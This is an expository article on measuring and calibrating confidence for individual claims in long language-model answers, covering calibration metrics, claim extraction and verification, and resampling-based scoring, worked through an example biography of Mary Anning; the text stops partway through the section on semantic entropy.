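# Calibrating confidence for individual claims in long answers, reasoning chains and agent work

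## What a calibrated confidence for one claim means, and how it is measured

A long text from a language model usually mixes true statements with false ones. Research on claim-level calibration aims to give each statement a number from 0 to 1 that readers can take as the probability that it is correct, and then to check over many statements whether the numbers match how often the statements are correct. Most of the measures come from work on probability forecasts, which statisticians have scored since at least 1950.

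Suppose that a user asks a model for a short life of the fossil collector Mary Anning and receives this:

> Mary Anning was an English fossil collector. She was born in Lyme Regis in 1799, the daughter of a cabinetmaker. With her brother Joseph she found the skeleton of an ichthyosaur, and in 1823 she uncovered a complete plesiosaur. The Geological Society of London elected her a fellow in 1835. She died in London in 1847.

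Eight of the passage's ten statements are true. The two errors are the fellowship of the Geological Society, which admitted no women in Anning's lifetime, and the place of her death, which was Lyme Regis. Suppose the answer carries a single confidence of 0.8. If that number means the chance that the whole biography is correct, it is far too high for a text with so many details. If it means the share of statements that are correct, it is exactly right, but the reader still doesn't know which two to look up.

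A *claim* is a single statement that is true or false on its own, and it is *atomic* if splitting it further would serve no purpose. "She was born in Lyme Regis in 1799" holds two atomic claims, a place and a year. *FActScore* (2023), a method for grading long model-written text, breaks an answer into atomic facts and computes the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. The Anning biography would score 0.8. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that biographies became the usual test material because they contain few subjective or vague claims and Wikipedia covers their subjects well. Human annotators checked model-written biographies of 183 people, fact by fact.

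Such a grade requires somebody to have checked the text, but a confidence has to be available before that check. *Claim-level confidence* is one number for one claim, and *response-level confidence* is one number for a whole answer. Extracting the claims with software is a separate problem with its own errors.

### Calibration and its error

A confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with frequency: of all claims given 0.8, 80% are correct. Write c for the confidence and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. Calibration then requires

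Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the confidence takes.

The condition concerns large collections of claims. No single claim can confirm or refute a confidence of 0.8.

Suppose a simplified version of the biography contains ten claims. Six are about well-documented matters, and the model has a 0.95 probability of getting each one right. The other four are about details, where that probability is 0.45. On average, 7.5 of the ten claims are correct. A scoring method that gives every claim 0.75 is therefore perfectly calibrated, since three quarters of the claims are correct over thousands of such answers. But it is useless to the reader, who sees the same number beside the birthplace and the fellowship. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) states that a constant equal to the average accuracy is always calibrated but carries no information about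 which predictions are more likely to be right.

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the claims into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b and n the number in total. The flat 0.75 has an ECE of zero. So does a method that gives each claim its true probability, 0.95 or 0.45.

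The ECE can be misleading because it depends on how predictions are binned. A method that gave 0.72 to the six safe claims and 0.78 to the four doubtful ones would rank the two groups in the wrong order. But with ten bins of equal width, all ten claims would fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.744 and the accuracy 0.75, so the ECE would be only 0.006. The choice of bins also matters with less contrived data. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of predictions. Lin, Lan and colleagues report that this choice, like the number of bins, can change which of two methods scores better.

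The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. For a claim that is right with probability q and carries confidence c, the expected value is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c². The flat 0.75 therefore scores 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. The true values score 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on each safe claim and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 on each doubtful one, which averages to 0.1275. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

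Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, and it is zero under perfect calibration. *Resolution* is how much accuracy varies between groups of claims with different confidences. The last term, the base-rate term, depends only on how often claims are correct. Here it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and no scoring method can change it. Both calibrated methods have a reliability term of zero. The flat method also has zero resolution, while the true values have a resolution of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which is the whole difference between their Brier scores of 0.1875 and 0.1275. Because of the base-rate term, comparing Brier scores between two sets of claims of unequal difficulty makes little sense.

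### Ranking

The third common measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how confidence ranks the claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) defines it as an average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect item, where a pair counts as 1 if the correct item has the higher score and 0.5 if the scores are tied. If every claim has the same confidence, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect claims tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

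In the ten-claim answer, the true probabilities have an AUROC of 0.82. They cannot reach 1 because nearly half of the doubtful claims turn out to be right and a few of the safe ones wrong. The table also includes an overconfident method, which assigns confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, and the reversed method described above.

| Confidence for the six safe / four doubtful claims | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | Expected Brier score | AUROC |
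|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.204 | 0.2095 | 0.82 |
| 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.006 | 0.2028 | 0.18 |

The overconfident method ranks the claims exactly as well as the true probabilities do, but its Brier score is worse than that of saying 0.75 every time. Real systems can show a similar pattern. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) audited 23,391 candidate answers from a system in which several models deliberate. The models stated an average confidence of 0.790 and were right 51.8% of the time. The ECE was 0.278, the Brier score 0.302 and the AUROC 0.721. The stated confidences ranked the answers fairly well, but their Brier score was worse than the roughly 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.518 would have achieved. The audit then fitted a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy (isotonic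 regression) and applied it to held-out answers. The ECE fell to 0.008 and the Brier score to 0.208. The AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.720, because a rising curve leaves the order of the scores almost intact.

An error of scale is thus often easy to correct with labelled examples. A poor ranking is harder to fix, because rescaling the scores can't separate right claims from wrong ones if the scores don't already do so. This is one reason why some researchers report AUROC alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so on the grounds that models' stated confidences are often badly scaled and that agreement between a handful of repeated answers can take only a few values. AUROC alone works for comparing signals, but a reader deciding whether 0.8 is good enough for a medical dose also needs to know how well the scores are calibrated.

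In long answers, AUROC also depends on which claims are paired. Suppose half of a model's biographies are of famous people, with 90% of claims correct, and half are of obscure people, with 40% correct. A method that gives every claim the average accuracy of its own biography, 0.9 or 0.4, is calibrated, and its AUROC over all claims together is 0.77. Within any one biography, all claims have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The scores separate famous subjects from obscure ones but don't help a reader tell which claims in a single biography are correct.

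*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore distinguishes *macro-AUROC*, which pools claims from all answers, from *micro-AUROC*, which compares only claims from the same answer. Micro-AUROC measures the within-answer ranking, so it is closer to the reader's problem. It was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many of the models tested. It is undefined for an answer whose claims are all right or all wrong, because there is no pair of a right claim and a wrong one to compare.

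### Using the scores, and the chance that everything is right

*Selective prediction* means keeping the claims whose confidence is above a threshold and dropping or checking the rest. *Coverage* is the share kept, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those kept. With the true probabilities and a threshold of 0.9, the ten-claim answer keeps its six safe claims, so coverage is 60% and the risk falls from 25% to 5%. The flat 0.75 can't separate safe claims from doubtful ones, because claims with equal scores pass or fail together, as *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, notes for its own thresholds. Despite its ECE of 0.006, the reversed method with a threshold of 0.75 would discard the six safe claims and keep the four doubtful ones, at a risk of 55%.

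Several measures summarise performance across all thresholds. The *prediction-rejection ratio* averages the accuracy of the top-ranked items over every possible cut, then rescales the result so that random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. Amit and colleagues found it almost perfectly correlated with AUROC in their data. Neither measure shows how much of the output will pass a strict threshold. In the audit of deliberating models, answers with a recalibrated confidence of 0.7 or more were 91% accurate but made up only 14% of all answers.

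Dropping only the doubtful claims avoids throwing away a text that is mostly sound. Amit and colleagues also give the example of a diagnostic system that lists several possible conditions. Clinicians can put the tests in a sensible order only if each condition has its own trustworthy confidence.

If the claims in the original ten-claim answer are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁶ × 0.45⁴, or about 0.735 × 0.041, which is 3%, even though on average three quarters of the claims are true. A response-level confidence of 0.75 and one of 0.03 can therefore both be calibrated for the same answer, the first for the share of true claims and the second for the whole answer being true. Readers can seriously misread either number if the system doesn't say which one it is showing. Even the trimmed answer, with its six safe claims, has about a 26% chance of containing at least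 one error.

Independence is a simplifying assumption here. Claims in a real biography tend to be right or wrong together. If a model has confused two people with the same name, for example, the birthplace, parents and career may all be wrong. Even if the same ten probabilities are calibrated, the chance that every claim is right could be anything from 0 to 45%, depending on how the errors are linked.

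### From short answers to many claims

Current research largely began with two 2022 papers on honest models, meaning models that report accurately how sure they are. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first used multiple-choice questions. When the model only had to choose a lettered option, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Calibration broke down when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Comparing a few concrete options is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is true.

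The second task was closer to judging a claim. The model answered a question, then saw the question again with its answer as a proposal, and had to choose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "True". This was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated once they were added. The examples improved AUROC much less. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before the judgement clearly helped on short answers, but helped less on computer programs and mathematical word problems, the two tasks with long outputs.

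Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know", and took the training labels from 30 sampled answers per question. On trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, without further training, the same predictor ranked questions better (AUROC 0.928) but had a worse Brier score (0.194). Once the training included arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.987 and the Brier score 0.042. On a task of completing passages from stories, the trivia-trained predictor gave low values to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. P(IK) did respond to evidence, rising from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame when the researchers put the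 relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had the model write its confidence as text, for instance "61%". They did this because a model splits its probability among all the ways of phrasing a claim, so a true claim with many paraphrases can have a low probability in each wording. Confidence expressed in words can apply to the claim itself, as when a person says that a vaccine will probably work.

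"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and similar tasks. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's average accuracy on that kind of problem, so an easy problem of a hard kind received too low a label. The model was then tested on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below a given limit, its written confidences had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for its own token probabilities and 0.341 for the constant confidence that scored best on the training data. On multiplication and division, the written confidences scored 0.155, worse than the token probabilities at 0.104 and slightly worse than the constant at 0.153. The constant also had a much lower calibration error there, 0.085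 against 0.190. These problems were about as hard as the training problems, so the constant was close to the average accuracy and had a low calibration error even though it gave every answer the same confidence.

Both papers assigned one confidence to each answer. Kadavath and colleagues applied P(True) to the whole answer even when it was a program or a worked solution. They named calibrated confidence in long-form dialogue as an eventual goal, and Lin, Hilton and Evans listed long-form question answering among the tests still to do. A survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, which covers work up to May 2025, found that most experiments still used questions with one short right answer, and that it was unclear how far their results apply to open-ended text.

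There are good reasons to doubt that they carry over unchanged. The answer to a trivia question can be judged as a single claim, but a page of text has to be split into claims that are judged separately. The claims also share a context, so an early mistake can affect what the model writes next. And good calibration on whole responses doesn't guarantee good calibration on individual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models on three sets of questions that call for long answers, and found that models that looked well calibrated on whole responses were poorly calibrated on the atomic claims inside them. It also found that using the confidences for atomic claims improved the calibration of the whole response.

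Reasoning models and agents, two newer kinds of system, make the problem harder. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, its *reasoning trace*, before it answers. A trace can contain hundreds of claims, including guesses the model later retracts, and a wrong step does not always make the final answer wrong. An *agent* is a system built on a language model that plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and acts on the results. Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of its actions and the observations that follow them. Some important claims in a trajectory are about the agent's own work, such as that a test has passed or that a file is safe to delete, and the agent may act on them before anyone checks them.

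## Splitting an answer into claims and deciding which are true

Every measure in the previous section compares a confidence with an outcome Y, correct or incorrect. An answer key supplies Y for a trivia question, but a biography has no answer key, so researchers usually use two language models to produce Y for each claim. An *extractor* splits the text into claims (*decomposition*), and a *verifier* compares each claim with a source. Both make mistakes, which can make calibration look better or worse than it is.

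A system that attaches confidences to claims also has to split the answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) work in three stages. They split the answer into units, score the units, and combine the scores. They note that the model that wrote the answer doesn't have to do the splitting.

### From a sentence to a label

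The last sentence of the Mary Anning biography is "She died in London in 1847." The extractor splits it into "She died in London" and "She died in 1847", then replaces "She" with "Mary Anning" because the verifier will see each claim alone. This rewriting is called *decontextualisation*. Many extractors also leave out opinions, such as a remark that Anning's life was inspiring, and some remove duplicates, so a date the text gives twice counts once.

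For each remaining claim, a search retrieves passages from Wikipedia or the web. The verifier compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided. Here the passages support the year but contradict the place, since Anning died in Lyme Regis. With one of its two claims supported, the sentence is 50% accurate.

Another extractor might keep the death as one claim, "Mary Anning died in London in 1847". That claim is false, so the sentence is now 0% accurate. Over the whole biography, the first way of splitting gives ten claims, eight of them true, or 80%. The second merges nationality with profession, and place with year for both birth and death. That leaves seven claims, five of them true, or 71%. Both splits are defensible, but a constant confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated under the first and nine points too high under the second.

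### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Current practice goes back to three systems from 2023 and 2024. *FActScore* splits text into atomic facts, which it defines as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse to label because ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A "supported" label means only that the source, here Wikipedia, supports the fact. The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-based PerplexityAI. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so an automated version followed.

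In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE keeps FActScore's extraction prompt but adds a step that resolves vague references and another that drops claims not worth checking.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both systems extract nearly everything. SAFE extracted true but trivial claims from one set of texts, such as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". Adding two such claims would raise the Anning biography's score from 80% to 83%. VeriScore keeps only *verifiable claims*, each describing a single event or state with the modifiers needed to identify it, such as time and place. Its extractor reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after,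 so it can resolve pronouns without a separate step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and its verifier reads up to ten results.

Restricting extraction to verifiable claims matters most outside biographies. VeriScore found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in model-written biographies and 0.03 in stories. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to look for lists with little unverifiable content and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

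VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which trains models to leave out doubtful claims, uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor.

### Claims that lose their context

Extracting a claim from an answer can change the claim's meaning. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model's answer about gold, which said the price could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price but left out the condition. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to everyday prompts and found 12.7% incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition and 38% referred to something ambiguous. Each answer also contained an average of 1.24 relations, such as one event causing another, that appeared in none of the extracted claims.

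To see whether this affects the labels, Liu and colleagues took a second set of answers, chosen because they contained many such problems, and had annotators complete the claims. This changed the labels of 24.9% of the repaired claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the incomplete versions had made the models look more accurate than they were. VeriFact automates the repair. Three language models flag incomplete or missing claims, and a model then rewrites or adds them. On the difficult set, GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's. A single model agreed only weakly with the annotators about which claims were incomplete (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.33). Combining the flags from all three models caught most of the problems but also produced many false alarms.

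Adding context makes claims longer, which brings back the problem of the two splits. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the statement that France has 64.5 million inhabitants as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Without the qualifications, "France has 64.5 million inhabitants" may look false when checked against a source that includes the overseas departments. If both qualifications are part of one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua keeps the core statement and its two qualifiers together for the search but counts them as three units, so a wrong year makes only one of the three false. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, its scores differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with almost 9 for VeriScore. The gain is modest, and an 8-point error per biography is still large for measuring calibration.

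Some sentences have no single right decomposition because they are ambiguous. Claimify, the extractor in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies sentences that have several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which one is meant. The paper also tests extractors on whether the text entails each claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable in the text, and whether missing context would change the verdict. The source text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims. The other two tests are harder to pass, since an extractor can copy the text faithfully and still omit an important condition.

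Claims also depend on each other. If the biography went on to say that Anning lectured to the other fellows of the Geological Society, the new claim would presuppose the false one about her election. *FActScore*'s annotators marked many such claims as irrelevant, a label that also covered material unrelated to the person. The irrelevant label made up 14% of the labels for InstructGPT, and the final score counts claims with that label as errors. Leaving them out would raise InstructGPT's score from 42.5% to 49.5%. Ten claims that rest on one mistake also provide much less evidence about calibration than ten independent claims would.

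### Claims that no source settles

Annotators for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% undecided. Some undecided claims were too vague to trace, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review". For others, the search results confirmed the separate parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

VeriScore merges contradicted and undecided claims into one category, "unsupported". Of the 144 claims in that category, the search results contradicted only nine. The accuracy of the whole set is 55% if undecided claims count as errors and 95% if they are dropped. Counting them as errors treats a lack of evidence as evidence of error, but dropping them probably overstates the models' accuracy, because invented details often leave no trace that a search could contradict. A calibration error is therefore very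 hard to interpret unless the study reports how it handled undecided claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives undecided claims a confidence of about 0.5 in its training data, compared with above 0.8 for supported claims and nearly 0 for unsupported ones.

Even a good source is incomplete. *FActScore* examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, the annotators had inferred the error from the whole page, often because it left out something Wikipedia should have included if true. Five claims were subjective, three labels were wrong, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent.

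### Precision without recall

All these percentages measure only precision, which a model can raise by writing less. They leave out *recall*, the share of relevant facts that the answer contains. SAFE introduced a combined score, F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. With S supported claims out of n, and a target of K,

P = S / n, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

For the Anning biography, P is 0.8. If K is 16, R is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. The choice of K has a large effect on the score. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model hallucinations, reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64.

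A fixed K requires as many facts for a simple question as for a complicated one. FactRBench, which Liu and colleagues published together with VeriFact, instead has a list of reference facts for each of its 1,096 prompts. The facts come from popular human answers for the Reddit prompts and from the checked answers of four language models for the rest. When asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied correctly that the country had no official language at the federal level, but didn't say why. Its precision was 100% and its recall 34%. The reference lists are also incomplete, and their use of answers from four of the twelve models tested may inflate the recall of those four. Good scores on a short, cautious answer don't show how well calibrated the same model's confidences would be on a fuller one.

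### Errors by the verifier

A verifier can misjudge individual claims and still estimate the overall score accurately. In *FActScore*'s tests on ChatGPT's biographies, a method that combined a small Llama model with a second check estimated the overall score at 58.7%, close to the human figure of 58.3%, because its errors largely cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately when used as the verifier, but it estimated the score at 65.1% because most of its errors were unsupported facts marked as supported. The error rate of under 2% that *FActScore* reports for its automated version refers to overall scores, whereas calibration needs correct labels for individual claims.

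The same texts can get very different scores from different verifiers. Biographies by GPT-4 scored 73.1% with one verifier and 59.9% with another, using the same extractor. *OpenFActScore*, with open models as both extractor and verifier, gave the same biographies 50.1%. The order of the ten models tested hardly changed, so any of these set-ups would work for ranking models. Calibration, however, depends on the scores themselves. An average confidence of 0.73 would look right with the first set-up and 23 points too high with the last.

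### What a 10% label error does

The previous section used an answer with six safe claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being correct, and four doubtful ones, each with a 0.45 chance. Suppose the verifier mislabels a random 10% of claims. A claim that is correct with probability q is then labeled "correct" with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, so the safe claims appear to be 86% accurate and the doubtful ones 46%. The table compares the true probabilities with a flat confidence of 0.75 and with a method that reports these distorted values.

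| Confidence (safe / doubtful) | ECE, true labels | ECE, 10% wrong | Brier, true labels | Brier, 10% wrong | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.1275 | 0.1765 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.1324 | 0.1716 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 / 0.75 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the faulty labels, the true probabilities look overconfident and have the highest ECE of the three, slightly above that of the useless flat score. The distorted values look perfectly calibrated. A developer who recalibrated the scores on these labels would replace the correct 0.95 with 0.86. More data labeled the same way would not help, because the labeling errors shift the average.

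AUROC also suffers, but more predictably. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived what happens when the errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let a be the share of claims labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of claims labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. Their result simplifies to

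measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1).

Here a is 0.964 and b is 0.75, so the distance from 0.5 shrinks from 0.32 to 0.23. The distance is multiplied by the same factor for every method tested on these labels, so the better method still scores higher as long as the factor is positive and the sample is large enough.

### When the errors follow the confidence

That protection disappears if the verifier is wrong more often on claims to which a method gives low confidence, or on those to which it gives high confidence. Suppose that half of the claims are short, and that 70% of both short and long claims are true. A method that gives every short claim a higher confidence than every long one has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to truth here. Now suppose the verifier rejects a fifth of the true long claims because no search result covers all their parts. Of 100 claims,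 35 of the 50 short ones and 28 of the 50 long ones get the label "correct". Only 7% of the labels are wrong, but the measured AUROC rises to 0.575, so a method with no information about truth could easily appear to have a weak signal.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in existing evaluations. They tested eight confidence methods on four models and four question sets, and varied only the test of correctness, using seven in all. One popular confidence score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities and so tends to fall as the answer gets longer. A popular test of correctness, ROUGE-L F1, measures word overlap with a reference answer and also favours short answers. The two therefore agree partly because of answer length rather than truth. Under word-overlap tests, length alone was competitive with real confidence methods, but it ranked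 last when a language model judged correctness.

People labelled 450 of the answers, and language-model judges agreed with them best. All the answers were single sentences, so the size of the effect in long texts is unknown. But the same effect can arise from any property that influences both the confidence and the label, and long texts may have several besides length. Rare words may lower a model's confidence and also make a claim harder to find. If one language model supplies both the confidence and the label, its misconceptions can affect both. Writing style may also influence human labels. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that an assertive style affects how many factual errors annotators notice, which would favour confidence scores that are high when the text sounds certain.

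### Better judges and exact answers

One remedy is a better verifier. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* gave language-model judges outside tools for checking facts and had them compare pairs of long factual answers. Judges based on GPT-4-class models agreed with the correct verdicts more often than human annotators did. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Without tools, GPT-4o's agreement was 63% with one prompt and 78% with another. These results may not carry over to labelling every claim in an answer, which is harder than choosing the better of two answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. For calibration, the check should also test whether the judge's error rate differs between high-confidence and low-confidence claims, since an overall error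 rate would not reveal the problem in the example above.

Better verification takes time and money, and some errors will remain. Amit and colleagues calculate that in a balanced set of claims, randomly mislabeling 10% lowers a perfect AUROC from 1 to a measured 0.90, and in the worst case the same number of errors could shift it by as much as 0.20. Their SALT benchmark avoids the need for a verifier by having models write long answers to tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program computes every correct entry in advance. The labels are exact, but the tasks contain none of the vague, conditional and disputed claims that make ordinary prose hard to check.

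## Scoring each claim by resampling, token probabilities, internal states and self-report

Scoring methods rely on the model itself because a claim needs a confidence score before anyone checks it against a source. Resampling methods have the model answer the same prompt repeatedly and measure how often the claim recurs. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigned to the claim's tokens, the network's internal states as it wrote the claim, or the model's own statement of how likely the claim is to be true.

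### One claim and five new answers

Take one of the false claims in the Anning biography, "Mary Anning died in London". To score it, a system sends the original prompt to the model five more times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. A *natural language inference* (NLI) model then reads each new answer and estimates the probability that it entails the claim, the probability that it contradicts it, and the probability that it does neither. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

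| New answer | What it says about her death | Entails the claim | Contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In Lyme Regis | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 2 | In 1847, no place given | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | In London | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 4 | In Lyme Regis | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0.02 | 0.02 |

*Claim-response entailment* is the average of the entailment column. For m new answers,

confidence(claim) = (1/m) · Σ P(answer j entails the claim),

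which here is 1.06 / 5 = 0.21. The claim gets a low score, as it should.

Two of the five answers don't mention where she died, and the score depends on how a method treats them. Averaging one minus the probability of contradiction gives 0.60, because silent answers count in the claim's favour. Dividing the probability of entailment by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities for each answer, then averaging, gives 0.40, because each silent answer scores 0.5. Bouchard and colleagues found that the probability of entailment alone, which counts silent answers against the claim, ranked claims better than either alternative for all five models and both datasets they tested.

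*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports a larger gap between two simpler scores. One is the share of new answers that support the claim, here 1/5. The other is a ratio that ignores answers that don't address the claim. It divides the number of supporting answers by the number that either support or contradict the claim, here 1/3. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, the share had an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.10, while the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.64 and a calibration error of 0.37. The false claim about the Geological Society suggests why. If one new answer repeated it and the other four didn't mention fellowships, the ratio would be 1, which means full confidence. If none of the five mentioned fellowships, the ratio would be 0/0. New answers probably omit invented details more often than they contradict them, so the ratio discards useful evidence by ignoring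 omissions.

Counting omissions against a claim can also give true claims low scores. Anning's father was a cabinetmaker, but most short biographies leave this out, so the claim scores low. The score measures how reliably the model mentions a fact as well as whether it would say something different, and a model may rarely mention a minor detail even if it would not contradict it.

### Claims and answers as a graph

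In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried to extract more information from the same sampled answers. They split several answers into claims, merge the duplicates, and draw a graph with a line from each answer to every claim it entails. The share of answers that support a claim is the number of lines at that claim (its *degree*) divided by the number of answers. Other measures of a claim's importance in the graph, called *centrality* measures, also take into account which answers the lines lead to.

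*Closeness centrality* is based on the number of steps from a claim to every other node. With m answers and n distinct claims, the version that Bouchard and colleagues use is

closeness = (m + 2(n − 1)) / (sum of the shortest distances to all other nodes).

The numerator is the smallest possible sum, with one step to each answer and two to each of the other claims. Suppose the five new answers together contain six distinct claims. "Died in Lyme Regis" is not in the original biography, but the graph includes it because two new answers contain it.

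| Claim | New answers that entail it | Share | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a fossil collector | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Was born in Lyme Regis | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 19 | 0.79 |
| Found an ichthyosaur with Joseph | 1, 2, 4 | 0.6 | 21 | 0.71 |
| Died in Lyme Regis | 1, 4 | 0.4 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Was a cabinetmaker's daughter | 1 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Died in London | 3 | 0.2 | 31 | 0.48 |

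The last two claims each appear in one answer, so counting can't separate them. Closeness puts the true one higher because answer 1 also contains four claims that other answers share, while answer 3 has only one. This helps if false claims tend to occur in unusual answers, but a false detail in an otherwise ordinary answer has its score raised as much as a true one would. Closeness is also hard to read as a probability, since even the worst claim in the table scores 0.48.

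Jiang and colleagues report that closeness improved AUPRC (a ranking measure based on precision and recall) by an average of 6.8% over earlier methods, for models such as GPT-4. But in later comparisons by Bouchard and colleagues, the best graph measure never beat claim-response entailment by more than 0.01 AUROC. The graph does have a practical advantage. It collects claims from all the sampled answers, so a system can replace doubtful claims with well-supported ones from other answers. This let Jiang and colleagues keep 70% more true claims than earlier methods at 95% precision.

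### Asking about the claim separately

A model writes each word based on the words before it, so an early mistake can shape a whole text. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. When sampled again, the model produced similar biographies, so the false claims looked well supported. When it was asked only about the person's profession, its answers varied.

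Question-based methods use this difference. In long-form *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model turns each claim into a question, such as "Where did Mary Anning die?", and the original model answers it several times without seeing the biography. Answers that entail each other form a cluster. If a cluster k contains a share p_k of the answers, the entropy is

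H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k.

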